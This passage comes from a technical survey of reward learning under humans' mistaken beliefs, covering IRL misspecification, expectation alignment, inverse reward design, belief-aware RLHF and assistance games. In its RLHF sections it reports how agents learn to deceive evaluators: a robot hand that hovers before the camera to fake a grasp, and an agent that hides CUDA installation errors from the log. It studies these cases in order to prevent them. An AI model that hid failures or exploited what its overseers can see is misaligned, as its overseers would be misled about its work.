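A learner might not need the exact construal if a nearly correct one led to a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) studied, for IRL in general, when a learner with a wrong model of behaviour still infers a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, a reward that ranks all policies in the same order.

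A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no errors in its model by either standard. By the strict standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β, the person's reliability. By the weaker standard, it tolerates any person who takes every action at least sometimes and most often takes the ones that are best under the true dynamics. Alice falls outside this guarantee because she systematically takes an action that is not the best one in the real city. None of the standard models tolerates wrong dynamics or a wrong discount factor by either standard.

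*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a small error in the assumed dynamics can lead to a dissimilar reward. Skalse and Abate had suggested in their previous paper that the reward would presumably be similar. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. They first remove differences that don't affect the ranking, and a distance of 0.5 then corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards. They proved that no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed if the assumed dynamics are wrong at all.

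Suppose a woman gains 100 if the kitchen door opens when she pushes it and loses 400 if it sticks. The door opens with probability 0.8, so a push is worth 80 − 80 = 0 on average. But she believes the probability is 0.81, so a push seems to her to be worth 81 − 76 = 5. A learner that sees her pushing the door and assumes she knows the true probability can explain her behavior with a reward of 5 per push, whether or not the door opens. It would then help her push the door as often as possible, although on average she gains nothing from it. If both stakes were ten times as large, the same error of 0.01 would produce an inferred reward of 50.

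Few people have such a reward. The theorem covers only the worst case, so one badly mistaken pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the learner does well on nearly all others. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards could exclude such pairs, but this works only if the true reward is in the restricted set. A joint learner also lacks a general guarantee if its list of construals includes one close to Alice's but not the exact one, because its dynamics are still slightly wrong.

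### Evidence that would separate them

The most useful observations come from situations where a preference and a gap in the person's map would lead to different behaviour, such as the street bakery and the one grid with an open route. Recording more trips to the fast-food restaurant would not help the learner distinguish the two.

A learner can also seek direct evidence about the map. Someone could adapt Ho and colleagues' questions about awareness and memory, and ask Alice after a walk whether she noticed that the building was open. Researchers already use drivers' eye movements and reaction times to model their attention. A robot could also tell Alice that she can walk through the building. If she then starts going to the bakery, her earlier trips are no longer evidence that she prefers fast food, and she gets better coffee.

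Without such evidence, the inference depends more on the prior. The prior can favour beliefs close to the real dynamics, as Reddy and colleagues' does, or assign a lower probability to someone overlooking a thing that matters a lot to them. The second choice is risky for people like Alice, who have overlooked the way to something they strongly prefer.

The learner also has to include the demonstrator's actual mistake among the possibilities it considers. Suppose Alice knows about the building but wrongly believes that the bakery closes before she leaves for work. A learner that considers only whether she knows about the door will tell her about it, see her go to the fast-food restaurant again the next morning, and conclude that she prefers it to the bakery.

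## A reward function that is right only in its author's model

Alice's wrong map of the city misled a learner that watched her walk. A false belief about the environment can also mislead a machine when its owner writes the reward function herself. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give the example of a supervisor whose agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can do nothing more once it gets there. The supervisor wants the safe end state but believes that switch A leads to it, when switch B does. She therefore writes a reward of 1 for pressing A and 0 for pressing B, and the agent ends up in the unsafe state.

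She knows what she wants, and her reward would have worked if she had been right about the switches. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore judge a reward by whether it leads to the outcomes its author expected.

### Defining a wrong reward

The supervisor has a model of the task, D_H, and the agent has another, D_R. The models share their states and starting state but may differ in their actions, dynamics and discount factors. An expectation limits the occupancy frequency of a set of states, which is how often the agent visits them, with later visits discounted. It consists of the set, a relation such as "=" or ">", and a number between 0 and 1. The supervisor's two expectations are that the safe end state should have an occupancy frequency above 0 and the unsafe one should have an occupancy frequency of exactly 0.

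Mechergui and Sreedharan don't assume that people have such numbers in mind. They also explain why a person can't simply list her expectations. The list could be very long, and she would probably leave out anything she thought impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table.

Two definitions connect expectations to rewards:

- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy she thinks the agent might choose would meet all her expectations in D_H.
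- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in D_R fails to meet one of her expectations there.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that for some pairs of models and some expectations, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. The proof uses the switches. The paper assigns each reward to a state and an action, and the agent can't act in the end states, so the supervisor chooses only two numbers, one for each switch. She will accept a reward only if A gets the higher number, but the agent reaches the safe end state only if B does. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to look for one true reward that holds in both models.

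### Whether the impossibility survives other kinds of reward

The proof no longer works if the reward can depend on the state that the agent reaches.

| Reward | Outcome in the supervisor's model | Outcome in the agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for pressing A | Safe | Unsafe |
| 1 for pressing B | Unsafe | Safe |
| 1 for arriving in the safe end state | Safe, by pressing A | Safe, by pressing B |

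The third reward is right in both models. Even a reward on states and actions would be enough if the agent could wait in the end states, because the supervisor could then reward waiting in the safe end state. The paper's general definitions allow every action in every state, but the example restricts them, as noted in a footnote. The restriction also causes a problem for the expectations, because the paper calculates a state's occupancy by adding up the actions taken there, and an end state without actions would always have an occupancy of 0.

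Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the choice between these kinds of reward "usually a formality" when modelling a task, because a modeller can compensate by adding states. The choice matters more when there are two models, because a reward for an action can include an assumption about where the action leads, and this assumption may be false in the other model. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if the true reward depends only on the state, then a reward learned through IRL that leads to the right behaviour under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

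But rewards on states have the opposite weakness. Abel and colleagues used two models to prove that some tasks have no single reward that works across environments. In one model, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the other model, these effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. This takes the agent to the first state in one model and to the second state in the other, so no reward on states alone works for both. A reward for the two correct actions would work. In both this example and the previous one, the reward is defined on something other than what the task specifies.

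The impossibility can hold even if the reward depends on the state, the action and the next state. Suppose a hospital robot has to visit both the pharmacy and the laboratory. Each opens only onto a hall, and from the hall the robot can go to either. The supervisor thinks that the robot's charging dock leads into the pharmacy, but it leads into the laboratory. In her model, the robot enters the hall from the pharmacy, so her reward has to make it turn towards the laboratory. In the real building, it enters from the laboratory and has to turn towards the pharmacy. Her model and the real building are identical from the hall onwards, so any such reward gives each turn the same value in both. A reward that makes the robot turn towards the laboratory in her model therefore does the same in the real building, where the robot goes back and forth between the hall and the laboratory and never visits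 the pharmacy.

Adding memory to the state solves this problem, as it did for the night guard. If the state records which rooms the robot has visited, a reward for completing the pair is right in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest adding such memory when a person wants the robot to visit states in a particular order.

Theorem 1 is therefore true, but the switches are a weak example of it. They show that a reward for actions can fail when its author is wrong about what the actions do. The hospital shows that a reward for outcomes can fail too, if the state leaves out part of what makes an outcome good. The theorem also covers a less interesting case, in which the agent cannot meet the expectations and every reward is misspecified.

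### Why the author may not write the reward that works

Even when some reward is right in both models, the supervisor may have no reason to choose it. In her model, pressing A never leads to the unsafe end state, so she can assign any value to that outcome without changing what she expects the agent to do. A reward of 1 for pressing A, whatever happens, and a reward of 1 for reaching the safe end state therefore look equally good to her.

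Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any two sets of dynamics and any reward R₁ that depends on the state, the action and the next state, there is another reward R₂ with the same average value as R₁ for every state and action under the first dynamics. R₂ can be chosen to have any average value under the second dynamics wherever the two differ. Behaviour under the first dynamics can't distinguish R₁ from R₂, so it gives almost no information about which reward to use where the dynamics differ.

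Inverse reward design (IRD) takes this ambiguity into account. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. They assume that she is likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind:

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃).

Here w̃ is the weight vector the designer wrote, w is the one she really wants, and M̃ is the environment she had in mind. The vector φ̃ holds the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃, and β sets how good she is at designing rewards. In the paper's main example, the designer thinks only of dirt, grass and targets, and the robot then comes across lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in M̃, so the robot treats all such weights as possible. It plans for the worst plausible weights and avoids the lava.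 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

IRD can be applied to the switches by treating the supervisor's mistaken model as M̃. Suppose the features are "pressed A" and "reached the safe end state". In her model these always occur together, so the robot considers a weight on one as likely as the same weight on the other. In the real task the robot can achieve only one of them, so it can't decide which switch to press. This is better than confidently pressing A, and asking the supervisor one question would tell it which to press. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be important, but their method doesn't ask any.

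Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that Theorem 1 rules out IRD because IRD looks for a single reward that fits both environments. The switches example doesn't support this argument, because IRD's rewards can depend on the state reached. The hospital example supports it better, at least when the features describe only the robot's current room.

### Planning for the expected outcomes

Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the agent should work out which outcomes the supervisor expected from her reward and then use its own model to plan for them. In their algorithm, an expectation is either a goal state that the agent must visit or a forbidden state that it must avoid. The algorithm assumes that the supervisor expects optimal behaviour and that the agent knows her model D_H, which it might learn with a method such as that of Reddy and colleagues.

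The agent can't simply read the goals off the reward. People often reward intermediate steps that they don't value for themselves, and they may not mention states that they consider unavoidable or impossible. But if a reward is human-sufficient, every optimal policy in D_H visits all the goals, and none visits a forbidden state. The agent can use this to draw up lists of candidates by linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear formula under linear constraints. The unknowns are the occupancies x(s, a), which have to satisfy

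Σ x(s, a) = 1[s = s₀] + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s | s′, a′).

The left side adds up the actions taken in s. On the right, the first term is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, and the second adds the discounted arrivals from other states. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Find the highest value V\* that any policy can achieve in D_H under the supervisor's reward.
2. For each state, look for a policy with value V\* that visits it. If there is none, the state may be forbidden.
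3. For each state, look for a policy with value V\* that never visits it. If there is none, the state may be a goal.
4. In D_R, find the policy that departs least from these two lists. Each listed state has a variable d ≥ 0 that measures the departure, and the program minimises their sum.

If every d is 0, the agent follows the policy. Otherwise it asks the supervisor questions about states with a positive d, such as "Do I need to avoid this one?" The agent makes any state she confirms a fixed requirement, removes any she doesn't from the list, and repeats the fourth step. It stops when it has a policy or can show that none exists. As printed, the constraint for goals requires only that occupancy plus d be at least 0, which is always true. Replacing the 0 with a small positive number would fix this.

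If the agent can wait in the end states, so that their occupancy matters, the algorithm solves the switch example without asking anything. The supervisor's reward for pressing A makes the safe end state a possible goal and the unsafe one possibly forbidden, so the agent presses B. The algorithm also solves the hospital example, where no single reward on the same states would work. All four places are possible goals, so the robot turns towards the pharmacy.

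Because expectations concern only states, they still apply when the agent has actions the supervisor doesn't know about. But if she wanted switch A pressed for its own sake, perhaps to test it, the algorithm would ignore that preference.

### How the method compares with inverse reward design

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes with five random versions. In one kind, the person doesn't know about a moving walkway that the robot can use. In the other kinds, she may be wrong about obstacles, doors, puddles or paths. The table shows averages for the largest grid of each kind.

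| Grid world | Size | Questions asked | Time in seconds | Expectations violated by the IRD variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The new method violated no expectations and asked about only a small share of the states. Minimax-regret querying, another method that asks questions, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

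The comparison with IRD is less informative. To save time, the researchers left out IRD's main step, calculating probabilities for the possible true rewards. Their variant gives a high reward to every possible goal and a penalty to every possibly forbidden state, then plans once. The penalized states include every state that the supervisor didn't expect the agent to visit, and most of these are harmless. If the agent has to leave the expected route, the variant can't distinguish a harmless state from one she wants it to avoid. With the new method, the agent can ask, and a program always answers correctly. The experiments therefore show that questions help, but not that inferring expectations works better than inferring a reward. They also used rewards that depend only on states, so the problem with the switches couldn't arise.

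*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption that the agent knows the person's model exactly, and instead gives the agent a set of possible models. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. She expects to cross the river and walk through the centre, and she may want to see both, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks every route includes them. The agent looks for such bottlenecks, states that every path to the goal passes through in at least one of the possible models. It asks about them only when it can't include them all, and it adds memory to the state to track which ones it has visited. On 8-by-8 grids it asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for an exhaustive baseline in three of the four environments. Tulli and colleagues have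 not yet tested the method with users, and they still assume that the person and the agent share one set of states.

### What a map between the two sets of states allows

Mechergui and Sreedharan assume shared states only for simplicity. They say their framework also works if a surjective abstraction map φ takes the robot's states to the person's, so that each of the person's states corresponds to at least one of the robot's. The person's model can then be coarser than the robot's, and her expectations are easy to translate. If she wants to avoid a coarse state, the robot has to avoid every detailed state that φ maps to it. If she wants to reach one, the robot can reach any of those detailed states.

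This last rule brings back the problem of the tidy kitchen. The woman expects tidying to lead to a meal, so the algorithm lists both "tidy" and "meal" as possible goals. But it requires only a nonzero chance of reaching each goal. With the dishes in the oven, a meal still follows with probability 0.1, so the oven and the cupboards both pass. The general definition of an expectation allows a stricter test, in which the probability of a meal must be at least the 0.86 she expects. The cupboards would then pass at 0.9 and the oven would fail. But setting a threshold on her coarse states, or asking her about them, would still not protect her grandmother's plates.

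As with lifting a reward, someone has to extend the map to states that the person never thought of, such as lava. Other mismatches rule out such a map. A navigation system that doesn't record whether a baby is asleep in the car has one state where the parent has two, and φ can't map that one state to both. The washing machine's single category for cotton shirts causes the same problem. The football fan's lucky socks break the other condition if none of the robot's states maps to "some luck left". The robot would then meet an expectation to avoid that state whatever it did, and could never meet an expectation to reach it.

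## Evaluators who misjudge what the AI did

An evaluator who only judges finished behaviour has less to predict than a supervisor who writes a reward and must anticipate where the agent's actions lead, but she can still be wrong about what she has just watched. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A learner searched for the reward function that best explained their choices, and the robot trained on that reward. About 900 choices were enough to teach it a backflip. But a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to move between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

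Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers now use to train language models, normally includes a version of the shared-state assumption. The learner treats each evaluator's choice as a response to the states the robot actually passed through, but evaluators who mistakenly thought a robot had grasped an object were responding to a grasp that never happened. Such mistakes are easier to make with language models, because users don't see most of the web pages a model reads or the commands it runs.

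### How feedback can reward a false impression

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from such evaluators. The agent produces a sequence of states s, but the evaluator sees only a sequence of observations o. She forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened and judges o by the return she expects, where the return G(s) is the total reward of a sequence:

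G_B(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), with the sum running over all state sequences.

The evaluator then chooses between two observation sequences according to the Boltzmann model, with G_B in place of Q\*. A learner that ignores her beliefs will mistake G_B for the true return.

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then stop, install CUDA (a software package that needs the drivers) with normal logging, or install CUDA with a command that keeps error messages out of the log the evaluator reads. The drivers are worth 1, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts another 1. The CUDA installation works half the time. If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure.

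| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average return | Average return the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

A visible failure has a return of −4 and a hidden one has a return of −5, but the evaluator values the hidden failure's log at −2, halfway between −5 and the return of 1 for stopping. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide failures. With these rewards, RLHF stops teaching this only if the evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability above 5/6.

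Her even odds may have been reasonable for an agent that sometimes stopped after installing the drivers. But once the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors, a log that mentions only the drivers always means a hidden failure. Her belief is out of date, just as the woman's estimate for a tidy kitchen became out of date when the robot started using the oven. Lang and colleagues show that if an evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment, the average return she expected would equal the true average.

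Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy. Success adds 5 and failure subtracts 1, and each is equally likely. With normal logging, only failures appear in the log. The agent can also produce a long log that reports success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it. Suppose this lowers the value of a success to her by 1. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, she thinks there is only a 0.1 probability that it was installed, so she values a silent success at 0.5 instead of 5. Trying the installation with normal logging therefore adds 2 on average, but she expects it to subtract 0.25. With the long log it adds 1.5, and she values it correctly, so the agent learns to produce the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this with a PhD student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to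 discuss what to do next.

They call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. Let J be a policy's true average return and J_obs the average return the evaluator expects from what she sees. E⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates the return, counting underestimates as zero, and E⁻ is the average amount by which she underestimates it. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows

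- deceptive inflation if both E⁺ and J_obs are higher;
- overjustification if both E⁻ and J are lower.

Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions. The main theorem covers cases where each state always produces the same observation and where RLHF learns a suboptimal policy and would not accept the truly optimal one. The learned policy must then show at least one of the two failures relative to the optimal policy. The proof follows from

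J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

The learned policy has a higher J_obs than the optimal policy but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This means its E⁺ is higher, its E⁻ is lower, or both.

### Taking the evaluator's beliefs into account

If the learner knows B, it can look for a return function whose expected values under the evaluator's beliefs explain her choices. Lang and colleagues tried this with the exact choice probabilities of simulated evaluators. The table shows what the agent learned to do in four cases.

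| Second package | Chance it installs | Evaluator's belief when the log doesn't mention it | Learner ignores beliefs | Learner models beliefs | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | Hidden failure: 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA | 0.1 | Hidden failure: 0.9 | Normal logging | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy | 0.5 | Silent success: 0.9 | Skips NumPy | Normal logging | Normal logging |
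| NumPy | 0.5 | Silent success: 0.1 | Long log | Normal logging | Normal logging |

Modelling beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases. In the other case, the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify the true reward. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only a weighted average of her values for the two kinds of success. A reward that is very high for success with errors suppressed and low for ordinary success fits her choices as well as the true reward does. The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck.

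They call the set of differences that feedback cannot reveal the ambiguity. A return function belongs to this set if some reward on states could produce it and its expected value is zero under every belief the evaluator can hold. Adding such a function to the true return changes none of her choices. In the NumPy example, the evaluator can't tell a silent success from a skipped installation, but there is no ambiguity, because giving each state its own reward restricts which return functions are possible.

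The CUDA example needs a belief for each combination of five logs and eight state sequences. A longer task would have far too many combinations, and nobody holds an opinion about every state of a computer. Lang and colleagues therefore suggested modelling people's expectations about the features that matter to them.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, developed this idea. They start from the human's own ontology, a set of features in which she describes what an AI did. For each trajectory ξ, let f(ξ) list how strongly each feature is really present, and let b(ξ) list how strongly she believes it to be present. A "reward object" w assigns a value to each feature. The trajectory is worth w · f(ξ) to her, but her feedback depends on

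w · b(ξ).

A human belief model consists of f, b and the set of values w that the learner considers possible. The earlier theory fits this form if every state is a feature, f counts discounted visits to each state, and b gives the visits the evaluator expects.

Haug and colleagues' teaching risk concerns features that a learner cannot see, but here the AI may see everything and the teacher is mistaken. The robot hand can be described with two features, "grasped" and "in front", where "in front" means that the hand is between the camera and the ball without holding the ball. The camera's position counts as part of the trajectory.

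| Clip | Actual features (grasped, in front) | Features the evaluator believes in |
|---|---|---|
| Hand grasps the ball, seen from the front | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hand hovers in front of the ball, seen from the front | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Hand stays away from the ball | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Hand hovers in front of the ball, seen from the side | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Suppose a grasp is worth 1 to her, hovering is worth nothing, and β is 2. If she sees only the first three clips, she prefers the hovering hand to the distant one with probability 0.88, the same probability with which she prefers a real grasp to the distant hand. A learner that doesn't model her beliefs attributes this preference to "in front" and assigns hovering a value of 1.

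A learner with access to her beliefs attributes the same preference to "grasped", because that is what she thought she saw, and correctly infers that a grasp is worth 1. But "in front" appears in none of her beliefs about the first three clips, so its value could be anything. If the learner assigned it a value of 2, that would fit all her choices, and the robot would still hover. Modelling her beliefs removes the false evidence for hovering without adding any evidence against it.

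After seeing the side view, the evaluator believes that the hand is in front of the ball, so she is equally likely to choose this clip or the one with the distant hand. The learner can then infer that hovering is worth nothing. The robot only had to show her the same behaviour from an angle that changed her belief.

In general, suppose the learner has enough comparisons to work out w · b(ξ) for every clip, with the distant hand fixed at 0. Adding a vector v to w then leaves the feedback unchanged if v · b(ξ) is 0 for every clip. The ambiguity is the set of changes v · f(ξ) that such vectors make to the true returns. With the first three clips, v = (0, 1) leaves the evaluator's feedback unchanged but adds 1 to the return from hovering.

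### When wrong beliefs are informative enough

A belief model is complete if it leaves no ambiguity in the returns. If the learner allows any values for the features, the model is complete exactly when every list of actual features can be written as a weighted sum of lists of believed features, with negative weights allowed. If something is already known about the values, a weaker condition may be enough. For example, the first three clips are enough if "in front" is known to have no value in itself.

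A model can be complete even if the evaluator's beliefs are incorrect. Suppose she sees the hand only from the front and is never sure whether it is grasping or hovering in front. A sharp clip makes her 90% confident of a grasp, while a blurred one makes her think both are equally likely. If a grasp is worth 1 and hovering 0, as before, she values the sharp clip at 0.9 and the blurred one at 0.5. The sharp clip alone would also fit both being worth 0.9, or a grasp being worth 0 and hovering 9, but only the true values fit both clips. The list for a real grasp, (1, 0), is 1.25 × (0.9, 0.1) − 0.25 × (0.5, 0.5).

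The learner can therefore use an evaluator who is always unsure, or even often wrong, if her beliefs vary enough and the learner knows what they are. If the learner takes her belief about the blurred clip to be 52% and 48% when it is really 50% and 50%, it infers that hovering is worth −0.05 instead of 0. If the second image had been nearly as sharp as the first, so that her belief was 85% and 15%, the same two-point error (taking it for 87% and 13%) would have led the learner to infer −0.6.

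Lang and colleagues proved that if an evaluator's beliefs about which state sequence occurred leave no ambiguity about the returns, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The bound on these errors gets worse as the beliefs come closer to leaving an ambiguity, which happens when different clips give the evaluator nearly the same impression.

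### Using a different set of features

A learner will seldom know the exact features in which an evaluator thinks. Lang and Forré therefore ask when it can use another belief model in place of hers. Suppose this model has features f̂ and beliefs b̂. It covers hers if, for every w she might have, it contains some ŵ such that, for every trajectory,

ŵ · f̂(ξ) = w · f(ξ) and ŵ · b̂(ξ) = w · b(ξ).

The covering model can then reproduce both what a trajectory is worth to the evaluator and what she thinks it is worth. If the model is also complete, the learner can recover her true returns from her feedback without knowing her features. The covering model contains a ŵ that matches her real values and explains her feedback. The learner may find a different ŵ that explains the feedback equally well, but in a complete model both assign the same return to every trajectory.

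A linear ontology translation is enough to guarantee covering. This is a matrix A that turns the learner's features into hers and also turns the beliefs in the learner's model into hers:

f(ξ) = A f̂(ξ) and b(ξ) = A b̂(ξ).

The learner can then represent her values w by ŵ = Aᵀw, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A.

Suppose the learner's model of the robot hand has three features: "firm grip", "loose grip" and "in front". The evaluator's "grasped" is the sum of the two grips, so her values of 1 for "grasped" and 0 for "in front" can be translated as (1, 1, 0). But the learner's model can also describe someone who cares how firmly the hand holds the ball. If every grasp looks equally likely to be firm or loose, the values (11, −9, 0) explain her feedback just as well, since their average over the two grips is also 1. A robot with these values would leave the ball alone if it could hold it only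 loosely, even though the evaluator would count a loose grip as a grasp.

The three-feature model therefore covers hers but isn't complete, even when the clips include the side view. This makes the theory harder to use, because a richer set of features is more likely to include everything the evaluator cares about but also allows more rewards that her feedback has to rule out. The learner could show her clips in which she can judge the grip. It could also assume that the grip doesn't matter, but that requires some knowledge of her ontology.

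There may also be no translation. A matrix can only add up features with fixed weights, so it can't turn the washing machine's counts of cotton and polyester clothes into counts of work and gym clothes. Nor can it express "grasped and lifted" if the learner's only features are "grasped" and "lifted", because each alone must contribute 0 while both together must contribute 1.

A more complicated formula wouldn't solve this second problem, because the evaluator is uncertain. If she gives "grasped" and "lifted" a probability of 0.5 each, she may think that the hand did either both or neither, so that "grasped and lifted" also has a probability of 0.5. Or she may consider them independent, which makes it 0.25. She could hold either view with the same two probabilities, so the learner needs a feature for the combination. Likewise, returns that are linear in features can describe someone who wants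 a ball grasped only if it is then lifted, but the combination has to be a feature of its own.

### Building the features from a foundation model

Nobody could write down all the features and combinations that evaluators might care about. Lang and Forré propose taking them from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, such as a language model. As such a network processes a description or a video, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. In outline, a learner would:

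1. record the model's activations when it represents what the AI really did, and use them as f̂;
2. record its activations when it represents what the evaluator believes the AI did, and use them as b̂;
3. find weights ŵ for which ŵ · b̂ explains her feedback;
4. score behaviour by applying the same weights to f̂.

For the robot hand, the model would have to represent a hovering hand in the first step and a grasp in the second. If the weights learned from the evaluator's praise pick out the activations that represent a grasp, the hovering hand will get a low score. Nobody has to define "grasped" or specify that it matters.

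This works only if a linear map can translate the activations into the evaluator's features. Lang and Forré find some encouragement in research on sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations as weighted sums of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often recognise what such a feature stands for, which suggests that many human concepts correspond roughly to directions in the activations. A linear map needs this kind of structure.

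But the theory also requires the same matrix to translate the evaluator's beliefs. A model may have a clear direction for "grasped" and still misrepresent what an evaluator believed about a particular clip. Suppose she believed the hand had grasped the ball, but the model encodes that the hand was only in front of it, and this information affects how the model represents her belief. The learner will then pair her praise with activations for "in front" and assign hovering the value of a grasp, as would a learner that ignored her beliefs.

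Completeness is also hard to satisfy at this scale. Suppose a model has 4,000 activations that can all vary independently and the learner allows any weights. The evaluator's beliefs must then vary in 4,000 independent ways before her feedback determines all the returns. In practice, a learner would have to favour some weights over others, perhaps those that use few features. That may work well, but finding the right returns then depends on whether this preference suits the evaluator.

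### Evidence for the separate steps

Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical, and later experiments mostly address its individual assumptions. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly changed their preferences. The paper's main example is a person who prefers a risky path because she wrongly expects the trained agent to follow it without mistakes. The study supports the idea that a learner should model beliefs, but it concerns beliefs about what the agent will be able to do, while Lang and Forré's theory mainly concerns beliefs about what the agent has done.

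The second step of the proposal requires a model to separate what someone saw from what really happened. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested this with short stories in which a character sees only one of two painters. The language model has to name the colour according to the character's beliefs. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, though one did much better when the painter the character saw acted last. Three models with about 7 billion parameters solved the task in either order, and the larger GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. These results make the step more plausible, although the stories state what the character can see. An evaluator who skims a long log may miss an error message on her screen, and a model given only the contents of her screen will then misjudge her beliefs.

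Other papers try to simplify the model of the evaluator or avoid needing one. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adding evaluators' knowledge and judgement to the usual formula for comparisons, without fully modelling what they believe happened. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that earlier belief models need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks. They instead train a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and penalises deception. Taking the features from a foundation model is meant to avoid specifying beliefs by hand.

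The robot hand would be a reasonable test of the complete method. Researchers could collect judgements of clips filmed from the front, build f̂ and b̂ from a model's activations, and use the side camera only to check whether the trained hand really grasps the ball. They would also need a comparison in which the learner uses f̂ in place of b̂, because a foundation model might already predict that people want the ball grasped, and the hand could then succeed without the belief model.

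## Assistance games in which human and assistant see different things

An agent trained with RLHF can gain by misleading its evaluator. In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing by fooling the human, because the reward depends on what she wants rather than on how she rates what she saw. But for years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, and in nearly all of those, both players could see the full state of the world.

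### Helping someone build a house

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier ones had fewer than 20. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Only the human sees the plan. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each wrong one.

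An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to place almost no blocks because most of those it placed early in training were wrong. Even after several adjustments, it built only 7% of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead adapted AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and the score. In the building game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the score depends on a plan the assistant can't see. Their version, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict both the human's actions and the plan. For each cell, the network estimates the probability of every type of block in the plan. If it gives stone a probability of 0.8 in some cell, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which the search can use.

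The assistant also needs a model of the human to train with. Simulated builders that maximised reward worked much faster than real people and predicted people's actions poorly. Builders that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with a builder that combines both approaches, searching for good moves but preferring those that people tend to make. The table shows how this builder did with different assistants.

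| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict human actions, then to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

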